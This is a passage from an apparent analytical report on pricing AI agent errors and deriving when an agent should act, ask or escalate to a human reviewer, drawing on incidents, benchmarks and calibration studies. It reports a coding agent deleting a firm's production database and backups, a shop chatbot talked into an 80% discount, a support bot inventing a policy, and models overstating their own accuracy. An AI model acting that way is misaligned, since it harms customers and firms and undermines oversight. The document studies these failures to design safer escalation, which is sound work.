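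The bot meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 1,000 times as many. The cost of a mistake like this depends on how much money the agent can reach, and the size of the intended payment is a poor guide to it. The refund desk's tool rejects any amount above the order total, so the worst refund is as large as the order. For an agent without such a limit, the cost estimate needs to start from the balance of the account it can spend from.

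Court and tribunal awards put an exact amount on a mistake, but they usually cover only part of its cost. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his flight. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) gives the total award as C$812.02. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, C$650.88 of that was damages, essentially the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare. The rest was fees and interest. The award leaves out the staff time the airline spent on the dispute and any customers it lost through the publicity.

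A more recent ruling awarded nothing. A user in China asked a chatbot app about university admissions, and it gave him the wrong campus address and promised him ¥100,000 if the answer turned out to be wrong. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026 because a promise made by an AI doesn't bind the company that provides it. A refund agent is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot, which was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer, than to the Chinese app, which was answering a general question about a university its provider didn't run.

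Some errors lead to disputes whose final cost isn't known yet. Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, describes a small British online shop whose chatbot answered customers overnight. In early February 2026, a customer got it to offer a 25% discount and, an hour later, 80%. He ordered £8,000 of goods and paid £1,600. The owner cancelled the order and returned the money, and the customer threatened to sue. Vedomosti doesn't identify the shop or give a source for the story. If a court enforced the discount, the shop would lose what it had paid for the goods minus the customer's £1,600, rather than the full £6,400 discount.

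Repair work and later consequences can be larger than the original loss, and there is rarely a figure for them. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had arrived to pick up a car. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS recounts how the rule spread on Hacker News and Reddit before a founder corrected it. Neither report gives a cost for the damage, so a firm using these cases would have to estimate the staff hours and lost customers itself.

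Insurance may eventually supply better figures for the cost of errors. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a startup called Armilla, for court claims against businesses whose AI products fail. A quote for such a policy gives a firm an outside estimate of its legal exposure, plus the insurer's margin. The quote leaves out the cost of mistakes that never reach court, which include nearly all mistakes at the refund desk.

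### Harms that come without an invoice

Some mistakes harm people without directly costing the firm money. In *CUEing User Simulators*, a help-desk agent disclosed one person's order information to another, which didn't lead to a refund. A firm can still weight such a mistake by asking the people responsible how many unnecessary escalations they would accept to prevent one wrongful action.

At the refund desk's prices, the answer is 19, as in the comparison with accuracy. If n is the number of unnecessary escalations and e is the price of one, the firm breaks even when their cost equals the net saving from preventing a wrongful action:

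n × e = w − e, which gives n = w/e − 1 = R − 1.

The same formula gives the cost of an error from the number of unnecessary escalations someone would accept to prevent it. If the help desk manager would accept 199 unnecessary escalations to prevent one disclosure, R is 200 and the disclosure costs $1,000. The wording of the question matters, because a manager who also counts the necessary escalation will answer 200, which is R itself.

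The question is easier to judge in terms of working time. Nineteen escalations at six minutes each take 114 minutes, so the manager is deciding whether a colleague should spend almost two hours reading harmless cases to prevent one wrongful refund. Comparing answers for different errors can show whether they are consistent. A manager who would accept 19 unnecessary escalations to prevent a wrongful refund and 199 to prevent a disclosure is treating one disclosure as about ten times as bad as a wrongful refund. If the manager thinks it is only two or three times as bad, at least one of those answers should be reconsidered.

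The people who bear the harm may put a different cost on an error than the people who run the agent. Reuters' *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* describes a McKinsey survey of 46,000 retail banking customers. Among those who already use AI, 72% would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it can approve on its own at $500. The cap roughly marks the point where a mistake becomes bad enough to justify an interruption. It doesn't account for how likely the agent is to be wrong, so a firm can't convert it into a price for errors without asking more questions.

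A severity scale is quicker when the list of mistakes is long. It sorts them into levels, for example from 1, where staff correct the mistake before the customer notices, to 4, where the customer loses something the firm can't restore. The levels only rank the mistakes, so a firm that used them as weights would treat four trivial slips as equal to one irreparable loss. The firm can instead ask the trade-off question once for each level, which might give weights of 1, 5, 19 and 400.

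Governments have an official figure for risks to life, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together spend $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. US agencies use such values to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and several have used figures above $10 million in recent years. Agencies set their own values and adjust them for inflation and income, so a firm should take the figure from an agency's current guidance and note which year's dollars it is in.

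Suppose a pharmacy's agent renews prescriptions, and a wrong renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If a death is valued at $10 million, that risk adds $10 to the expected cost of each wrong renewal. This method suits small risks spread over many people. It doesn't estimate what a court would award a family, and some harms should not be included in the calculation at all.

### How the prices go wrong

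Double counting is an easy mistake because the costs being added can overlap. A manager who accepts 199 unnecessary escalations to prevent a disclosure has probably already considered the customers who would leave, so a separate row for lost customers would count them twice. A firm also overstates the loss if it values a customer at $800 of future revenue instead of profit, since part of that revenue pays for goods and staff it wouldn't need if the customer left.

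A single average cost is misleading when mistakes differ greatly in size. An average wrongful refund of $80 could come from 95 refunds of $30 and five of $1,030. With the same recovery rate, repair time and risk of losing the customer, a wrongful refund of $30 costs $65 and one of $1,030 costs $765, so the average is still $100. But the cost ratio is 13 for the small refunds and 153 for the large ones, so an agent that uses 20 for both will escalate small refunds too often and large ones far too rarely. The agent knows the amount before it acts, so the firm can give large refunds their own row.

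Projections can also pass for measurements. Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, sets out a mathematical method for checking whether customer service agents that are each safe alone could together do something forbidden, such as exporting account data in bulk. It includes a business case for a telecoms company with 10 million customer service transactions a year, which arrives at a net benefit of $20.7 million a year. The largest item is $12.24 million from customers who would otherwise have left:

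500,000 customers at risk × 85% identified × 40% contacted × 15% persuaded to stay × $480 each = $12.24 million.

No company has measured any of the three percentages in use. Spera acknowledges this, labels the revenue figures as projections, and proposes a pilot with 10,000 sessions to test the 85%. Someone copying the total into a presentation can easily leave out the label.

Some of the framework's labels overstate its evidence. Its tables mark several dollar figures as "proved", including $14.6 million a year for correcting forbidden combinations of actions. The proof covers only whether the new design can allow such combinations, and the rate at which they happen under the old design comes from a separate industry report. The sensitivity analysis also has an error. Lowering the share of sessions at risk from 5% to 2% should take about $7.3 million off the total by the formula above,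 but the table takes off only $4.4 million. To avoid mislabeling its own figures, a firm can note beside each one in its cost table whether someone measured, estimated or guessed it, and when.

A cost rule can distort the result even when every payment is recorded. *Agent Money Benchmark* counts the whole cost of a failed payment task as wasted, including the cost of running the model. If the failure involved a payment error, that whole cost counts as money lost. In one task, two of Anthropic's models had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed after spending $0.022 in all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed after spending $0.013 in all. The rule counts that full $0.013 as lost, 13 times the overcharge, plus the cost of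 running the model.

The rule is a reasonable way to judge which agent to trust with payments. Sonnet paid again all nine times a seller asked it to, and Opus refused all nine times, which would matter to a client whose filings cost $1,000 each. But a firm that entered the rule's output in a cost table as dollars lost would be far off.

The benchmark's headline figure needs the same care. It is the estimated waste per $100, with spending split evenly between payment tasks and research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest, at $21, and made no payment errors. Of that, $19.60 is the share of its research costs that corresponds to points its answers missed. An answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted, whether the missing fifth is a detail the client never needed or the one fact that would have made the answer useful. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates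 the service through which the models ran.

Weighting by cost can change the result considerably. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available points on the research questions when each question counted equally, but 65.5% when each counted in proportion to what it cost to answer, because it did worse on the expensive ones. The mix of work also matters. Chen and colleagues found that Fable wasted a smaller share of its spending than Opus 5.5 on both payments and research, so Fable does better at any fixed mix of the two. Opus did better when they pooled each model's actual spending, because the two models had divided their spending differently between the tasks. Among all 12 models, Fable has the lowest estimated waste until payments make up about 83% of spending, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from there to 97%, and Astra above that. A firm therefore has to know how its own spending divides before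 it can use the ranking.

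## Working out when the agent should act and when it should hand over

Once a firm has priced its errors, it can calculate the act threshold for any case. Let p be the agent's chance of handling the case correctly. An agent that acts is wrong with a chance of 1 − p, and each wrongful action costs w, so acting costs (1 − p) × w on average. Escalating costs e. The agent should therefore escalate when

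e < (1 − p) × w,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − e/w.

At the refund desk, e/w is $5/$100, or 5%, so the agent should act when it is at least 95% likely to be right. Since R is w/e, the threshold also equals 1 − 1/R.

At exactly 95%, acting and escalating both cost $5. With a lower threshold, the agent would act on cases where acting costs more than $5, and with a higher one, it would escalate cases where acting costs less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use this to prove that no other threshold has as low an expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The proof does not cover whether a language model can estimate p accurately.

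The formula for the threshold does not include the base rate, so the threshold would stay at 95% even if cases that need a person became twice as common. More cases would fall below it, and the reviewer would have more work.

### One threshold for every case

The confidence threshold for acting rises with the cost of a mistake. If escalating costs $5, the threshold is 75% when a mistake costs $20, 95% when it costs $100 and 99.75% when it costs $2,000. An agent that is 90% sure should act in the first case, because its expected loss of $2 is less than the cost of escalating. It should escalate in the other two, where its expected losses are $10 and $200.

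Many firms would find it simpler to set one confidence level for everything the agent does. To see the drawback, suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases of each type, and its chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 20% within each type.

| Cost of a wrongful action | Total cost with its own threshold | Total cost with 95% for everything |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | $3,875 |
| $100 | $4,375 | $4,375 |
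| $2,000 | $4,969 | $16,250 |
| **All three** | **$11,344** | **$24,500** |

In the $20 row, no case is risky enough to justify a review, so the agent should act on all 1,000, but the 95% setting sends 750 of them to a person. In the $2,000 row, the 95% setting lets the agent act on 250 cases with an average error rate of 2.5%, and those mistakes cost $12,500. The best single threshold would be about 99.3%, and it would still cost about $14,700, or 30% more than using three thresholds.

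*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also concludes that, for software that reads financial documents, no single confidence level suits every field on a form when the fields differ in what an error costs, what a review costs and how good the reviewers are.

At the refund desk, the $30 and $1,030 refunds priced earlier would have thresholds of 92.3% and 99.3%.

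### Refunding, refusing or escalating

The refund agent can also refuse, and a wrongful refusal costs $110. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) work out the rule for this kind of choice in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*. Their small model runs on a device and can answer yes, answer no, or send the case, at a cost, to a larger model or a specialist.

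Let f be the chance that the customer is owed the refund. Refunding costs (1 − f) × $100 on average, and refusing costs f × $110. The agent should refund when f is at least 95%, refuse when f is below $5/$110, or 4.5%, and escalate everything in between. If the firm used its own net cost of $30 for a wrongful refusal, the agent would refuse whenever f was below 16.7%, and about one in six of the customers closest to that cutoff would be owed their money.

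The choice between refunding and refusing is hardest when both have the same expected cost, which here is about $52 at f = 47.6%. If a review costs more than that, the agent should always decide for itself. When the two errors cost the same, the rule reduces to Chow's.

In tests on images of breast tissue, the best pair of thresholds cost less than the best single threshold on the model's confidence. The derivation treats the larger model's answer as the truth, but a human reviewer also makes mistakes.

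### Reviewers who make mistakes

Some reviewers take over a case and decide it afresh. Let q be the chance that such a reviewer is right (a different q from the one in the formula for w). An escalation then costs e for the review plus (1 − q) × w for the reviewer's own mistakes, and the agent should escalate when

p < q − e/w.

If the reviewer is right 98% of the time, the refund desk's threshold falls from 95% to 93%. An agent that is 94% sure should act, because acting has an expected cost of $6, while escalating costs $5 plus an expected $2 in reviewer errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives the same rule and notes that the threshold can fall to zero or below, in which case review is never worth the cost. With this reviewer, that happens when a mistake costs $5.10 or less.

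Other reviewers only see what the agent proposes to do, and approve or reject it. What matters then is the catch rate, k, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. Escalating prevents a loss of k × (1 − p) × w, so it is worth its price when

p < 1 − e/(kw).

The refund desk's threshold is 93.75% if the reviewer catches 80% of wrong proposals, and 90% if the reviewer catches half. The firm has to measure this catch rate, k, for example by putting known mistakes into the reviewer's queue.

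| Cost of a wrongful action | Perfect reviewer | Decides afresh, right 98% of the time | Checks proposals, catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 73% | 68.75% |
| $100 | 95% | 93% | 93.75% |
| $2,000 | 99.75% | 97.75% | 99.69% |

How the reviewer works matters most when mistakes are expensive. Suppose the agent is 99% likely to be right about an action that would cost $2,000 if wrong. Letting it act alone costs $20 on average. Sending the case to the checker costs $9, which is $5 for the review plus $4 for errors that slip through. Sending it to the reviewer who decides afresh costs $45, because that reviewer would get 2% of such cases wrong. Those errors account for $40 of the total, so even a free review would be worse than letting the agent act.

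The formula for k assumes that the checker never rejects a correct proposal. If the checker blocked 1% of correct refunds, at $110 each, the 93.75% threshold would fall to about 92.5%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) measured the effect of overrating reviewers in an environmental case study with simulated reviewers. The system was 92.7% accurate without review. When its rule assumed perfect reviewers, accuracy rose to 93.6% if they were actually right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% if they were right 90% of the time. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, a rule that used the true figure escalated 36.8% of cases instead of 44.0% and cut the cost by about a fifth. Accuracy was still only 84.2%, well below the figure without review.

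A firm that minimizes expected cost should therefore send fewer cases to a worse reviewer. A firm that instead sets a reliability target for the agent and reviewer together will send more. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of company agents, set such a target and found that lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Weaker reviewers lower the combined reliability, so the agent has to limit itself to its safest cases to meet the target. Of the 496 policies, 311 sent every case to a person.

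The cost of a review also changes with the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time on one draft delays everything else in the queue, so the longer the queue, the riskier a draft must be to justify a check. If a busy week raised the refund desk's cost per escalation from $5 to $10, the confidence threshold for a $100 mistake would drop from 95% to 90%. A firm that keeps the threshold at 95% all year assumes that its reviewers are never overloaded.

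### Marginal error and average error

A break-even error chance of 5% is the highest chance of error the agent should accept in any single case, not a target for its overall error rate. Its average error rate across all the cases it acts on should be lower.

Suppose again that the chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 20%, this time across 10,000 cases at the refund desk. The agent should act on the 2,500 cases with an error chance below 5%, and its average error rate on those will be 2.5%. A manager who aims for an average of 5% has to let the agent act on every case with an error chance of up to 10%.

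| Rule | Cases the agent acts on | Average error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0 | none | $50,000 |
| Act below a 5% chance of error | 2,500 | 2.5% | $43,750 |
| Act until the average error is 5% | 5,000 | 5% | $50,000 |

The agent saves $6,250 on the safest 2,500 cases and loses $6,250 on the next 2,500, where acting costs $7.50 on average and a review would have cost $5. Whatever the mix of cases, if the average error rate on the cases where the agent acts equals e/w, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, then acting costs e on average and the firm saves nothing compared with escalating every case.

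An appendix to Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, makes this mistake. Conformal risk control uses labelled test cases to choose a confidence cut-off, so that the average error among the answers a model gives stays under a target with high probability. The appendix sets out to choose the best target when errors and abstentions have different costs. It writes the expected utility as

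U = −(cost of an error) × (error rate among answers given) × (share answered) − (cost of abstaining) × (share not answered),

and gives the optimal target as the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. Putting that target into the formula turns the first term into −(cost of abstaining) × (share answered). The two terms then add up to the cost of abstaining on everything, however many answers the model gives. A model that exactly met the "optimal" target would save nothing.

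The appendix gives no derivation for its target. Kotte correctly says in the body of the paper, crediting Chow and others, that the best rule sets its cut-off on the risk of each individual case. The paper's main results, about when a target can be guaranteed, do not depend on the appendix. The target correctly becomes stricter as the penalty for abstaining falls, and a model that stays well under it would reduce losses somewhat. The target would also be correct if the agent could not tell its cases apart, since the marginal case and the average case would then be equally risky.

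The right average error rate can't be calculated from the costs alone, because it also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases had a 1% chance of error and the other half 30%, the same 5% cut-off would leave the agent acting only on the first half, with an average error of 1%. A firm should base the cut-off on individual cases and treat the average as a result. An approver who sees an average error of 2.5% next to a break-even point of 5% may conclude that the agent could handle more cases, when it is already at the best setting. The threshold is in the right place if the agent is wrong on about 5% of the cases just above it.

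### Tasks with many steps

An agent working on a long task can hand it over at any point. Its chance of success becomes clearer as it works, but each step costs money. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the threshold to this situation, with a small language model as the agent and a larger, more expensive one in place of the reviewer.

Say the task has T steps, the agent has taken t of them, and each step costs s. Handing over now costs e + (1 − q) × w. Finishing alone costs (T − t) × s for the remaining steps plus (1 − p) × w. Money already spent is the same either way, so it drops out. The agent should hand over when

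p < q − e/w + (T − t) × s/w.

This is the rule for a reviewer who decides from scratch, plus a term for the work that handing over would save. If the refund agent had 20 steps left at $0.10 each, its threshold would be 95% instead of 93%, falling back to 93% by the end of the task.

The formula makes the agent hand over too readily early on, because it only compares handing over now with finishing alone and ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Shaikh finds the better rule by working backwards from the last step, where the choice is simple. At each earlier step, the agent compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost from there on.

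Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks of 40 steps each, in which the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the large one 90%. A wrong answer cost 1, handing over cost 0.15 and each step cost 0.002. The formula's threshold at the first step was 82.8%, far above the small model's starting 60% chance of success, so it handed over 62% of tasks immediately. Working backwards gave thresholds of only 2% to 8% until the final step, where the threshold jumped to 75%, because each step cost so little that it was worth waiting for more evidence. Including both errors and computing, the formula cost about 0.195 per task and the backward method about 0.151. A single constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, cost about 0.153, which would be close enough for most firms.

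The simulation favours the method because it was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Each step gives an independent clue about whether the agent will succeed, and the agent knows exactly how to interpret the clues. When Shaikh made some failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% as the share of disguised failures rose to 30%. The agent also escalated 37% of the time instead of 47%, because the disguised failures looked safe. Shaikh proves that at the formula's threshold, the extra cost of inaccurate estimates is at most w times their average error. Estimates that were off by three points on average would add no more than $3 a case to the refund desk's costs.

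Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 62.3% of them and its 7B version solved 80.9%. A statistical model estimated the small model's chance of success from its uncertainty about each word it generated. Handing over whenever the estimate fell below 50% sent 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly less text than the small model alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over solved 75.0% but took 1.41 times as much text.

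The saving is smaller than it looks because the comparison counts words from both models equally, even though the smaller model is cheaper to run. The test used one pair of models, one run, and a constant threshold instead of the backward method. The estimates were also weakest at the start, when the agent could save the most. Given one task the smaller model would solve and one it would fail, they ranked the two correctly 51% of the time at the start, barely better than chance, and 76% at the end.

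For an agent that acts on the world, the theory's largest gap is its assumption that only the final answer can be wrong and that earlier steps cost money but do no damage. An agent that sends an email at step 3 and issues a refund at step 9 can cause harm at both steps, so it needs to compare p with the threshold for each action before taking it.

The programming test also contradicts the assumption that the larger model is equally reliable on every task. It solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the small model failed. The tasks an agent has most reason to hand over are often hard for the recipient too.

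### Escalating where help would change the outcome

Each of these thresholds is a special case of the rule that the agent should escalate when a review would lower the chance of a mistake by more than e/w. A perfect reviewer lowers that chance by 1 − p, a reviewer who decides afresh by q − p, and a checker by k × (1 − p). If q or k varies from case to case, the agent needs more than p to decide whether to escalate.

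Suppose the refund agent is 60% sure about two cases. In one, a customer says a parcel never came, and a reviewer who checks the courier's records would be right 99% of the time. In the other, no record exists, and the reviewer would be right 60% of the time, like the agent. Escalating the parcel case saves an expected $39 in errors and escalating the other saves nothing, but a threshold based only on the agent's confidence would escalate both or neither.

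Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, base their rule on this difference. They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. Support can come from a person, a database or any other tool. Where answers are checkable, help counts as valuable only if the agent would have been wrong without it and right with it. They want the agent to ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting the missed-support error, which is the share of cases where help would have made a difference but the agent acted alone. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support is above a fixed threshold. Their model counts every request equally, so the agent should ask where help is most likely to matter.

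The paper bases its threshold on the tolerated share of missed cases. A firm that knows its costs could set the threshold at e/w, which is 5% at the refund desk, as long as help never makes the outcome worse. The paper's definition counts the value of help as zero when a reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one, although the firm loses w.

The agent learns whether support would have helped only when it asks for it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have it ask whenever its estimate of the value of support is above the threshold, and also at random in a small share of the remaining cases. The agent uses each answer to update the estimate and the threshold. The random requests cause some unnecessary escalations, but without them the firm would never discover mistakes in cases that the agent treated as safe.

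The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, but it is loose. With random requests in 5% of the low-scoring cases, and at 95% certainty, it allows the missed share to exceed its target by more than eight percentage points even after 100,000 cases in which help mattered. After 1,000 such cases, it allows an excess of more than 80 points, which makes it effectively useless. In the experiments, the missed share still settled at the target.

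Those experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, plans for a household robot and hard mathematics problems, each with three models. Kiyani and colleagues compared their method with letting the model decide when to ask for help, holding the missed share equal. When the method used a numerical summary of each case to learn whether help tended to matter, it asked less often than the model did in all 12 combinations of task and model. When it used only the model's confidence, the results were erratic, and in some combinations it asked more often than the model did. These results support estimating the value of help separately from the model's confidence.

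There is less evidence about human reviewers, because the help with mathematics came from a stronger model and the help with tables came from database queries. The researchers counted requests for help but did not measure anyone's time. They acknowledge that real agents may have several kinds of help at different prices. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

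### Asking the user

An agent can also ask the user a question and keep the case. Asking costs less than escalating, but the user can settle only some doubts.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for choosing between asking and acting. For each question it could ask, the agent imagines the possible answers, estimates how well it could act after each one, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the result is positive for any question, the agent asks the one with the highest result. Otherwise, it acts.

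Suppose a customer with two recent orders asks for "my refund", and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that they mean the newer order. Acting on that guess costs 30% × $100, or $30, and escalating costs $5. A question costs perhaps $0.50 in the customer's time. If 80% of customers reply, and a reply leaves a 1% chance of error, the expected cost of asking is

$0.50 + 80% × $1 + 20% × $5 = $2.30,

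where the last term covers escalating the cases in which nobody answers. Asking is the cheapest of the three options, even though the agent was far below its act threshold.

A question is useless if every answer would lead to the same action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive value as information unless its answer changes what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or what its later actions are worth. If the agent suspects that a stranger is claiming someone else's order, asking "Is this your order?" achieves nothing, because honest and dishonest customers will both say yes. Asking the verified account holder to approve a $2,000 payment can be worthwhile even when the agent is sure what they want, because approval gives it permission.

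An agent can also find out what the user wants by acting and letting the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes this chance for correction into account. Suppose the agent changes a delivery address and tells the customer, and 90% of customers would notice a wrong address in time to fix it at a cost of $1. A mistake that would otherwise cost $20 then costs $2.90 on average. This is less than the price of an escalation, so escalating isn't worthwhile however unsure the agent is.

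The burden of a question depends on who answers it and what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, while an agent that asks can do other work as it waits. The paper also describes earlier research by Suri and colleagues, who separate uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Asking a customer can settle which order they meant, but not whether the agent has read the refund policy correctly.

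## Whether the agent's own confidence can drive the decision

The decision to act or escalate depends on the costs of the two errors and on p, the agent's chance of being right. The examples so far have taken p as given, but in practice a firm has to estimate it. The simplest way is to have the agent output a confidence estimate before each action. That estimate is usable only if it matches how often the agent is right.

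### How a biased confidence moves the threshold

A calibrated agent is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. If it states 90% confidence in 1,000 cases, it gets about 900 right. Testers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group cases by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from the success rate by ten percentage points on average.

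An agent that overrates itself by 10 points states 95% confidence when its chance of being right is 85%. If a firm tells it to act at 95%, it will therefore act when its chance of being right is only 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, when the threshold itself is right, expected cost rises with the size of this bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

Suppose again that the refund agent's chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 20% across 10,000 cases, with the threshold at 95%.

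| Bias in stated confidence | Cases the agent acts on | Average error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points too low | 0 | none | $50,000 |
| 3 points too low | 1,000 | 1% | $46,000 |
| None | 2,500 | 2.5% | $43,750 |
| 3 points too high | 4,000 | 4% | $46,000 |
| 10 points too high | 7,500 | 7.5% | $68,750 |

The loss here grows with the square of the bias, so a 3-point bias costs $2,250 and a 10-point overestimate costs $25,000. At worst, underconfidence makes the agent escalate everything, which costs the firm only what the agent would have saved, while losses from overconfidence have no such limit.

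Raising the threshold doesn't always fix the problem, because stated confidence can't go above 100%. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 points would state 100% for every case in which its real chance is 90% or more. If the firm let it act on those 5,000 cases, it would get 5% of them wrong on average, and the firm would save nothing compared with escalating them all.

The agent's confidence has to discriminate as well as be calibrated, meaning that it is higher in the cases the agent gets right. If the refund agent stated 95% for every case and was right in 95% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help show which cases to escalate. Testers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than chance. Rescaling the numbers can repair calibration,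 but it can't repair discrimination because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

### What eight models did without being told the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from five datasets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, or whom a self-driving car should save in an ethical dilemma. The researchers report the dilemmas separately, and the models escalated 68% to 100% of them, with or without extra information.

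Each test had two turns. In the first, the model saw a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Because the researchers knew p for each case from the hint, they could measure how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

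The basic prompt included no information about costs, so each threshold reflects the model's own default. The best threshold is 1 − 1/R, so a given threshold would be justified by a cost ratio of R = 1/(1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
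| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini's default suits a firm whose mistakes cost only about twice as much as a review. At the refund desk, where the ratio is 20, it would act far too often. A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above half even when the hint is always right, which no cost ratio can justify. The larger ratios are rough, because small changes in a high threshold change the ratio a lot (93% corresponds to 14 and 97% to 33) and because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

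The researchers then removed the hint, so the model had to rely on its own sense of how accurate it was. They found the accuracy at which the same model had escalated equally often when given hints, and treated that as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. They compared this estimate with the model's actual accuracy for 304 pairs of a model and a condition, such as applicants in one range of credit scores. The model was overconfident in 201 pairs, or 66%.

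Averages hid much of the error in the models' self-estimates. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Correcting it by the average gap of 2 points would have left these errors almost unchanged. A model's self-estimate was also largely independent of its tendency to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, yet escalated more than almost any other. A firm therefore has to measure both. The self-estimate is the weaker measurement because it is inferred from behaviour, on the assumption that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

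### Stating the costs, and training on them

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move the thresholds. They set R at 4, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and told some models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They also let some models reason longer before deciding. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the hint's accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

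| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. With both changes, it got about four in five decisions right. That accuracy figure gives both kinds of error the same weight. It is also less certain than the results without extended reasoning, because it comes from 50 cases per condition rather than 250.

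Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, helped much more. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by R and escalating if the result was above 1. The examples covered three of the datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did as well on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

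When the researchers took the hint away, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still multiplied correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model judged cases, because at five of the six cost ratios any accuracy in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depended on the accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

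The fine-tuning result is therefore strong evidence that a small model can learn to apply the threshold rule when a hint supplies p, but it is no evidence that the model can estimate p, which is the difficult part. A line of ordinary code could also apply the rule, without error or training.

### Newer models on longer tasks

Most of the eight models were small or already old by 2026, and a yes-or-no prediction is much simpler than an agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three stronger models on 100 software tasks that each required changes to several files. After one agent wrote its changes, a second agent running on the same model reviewed them and estimated the chance that they worked.

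| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
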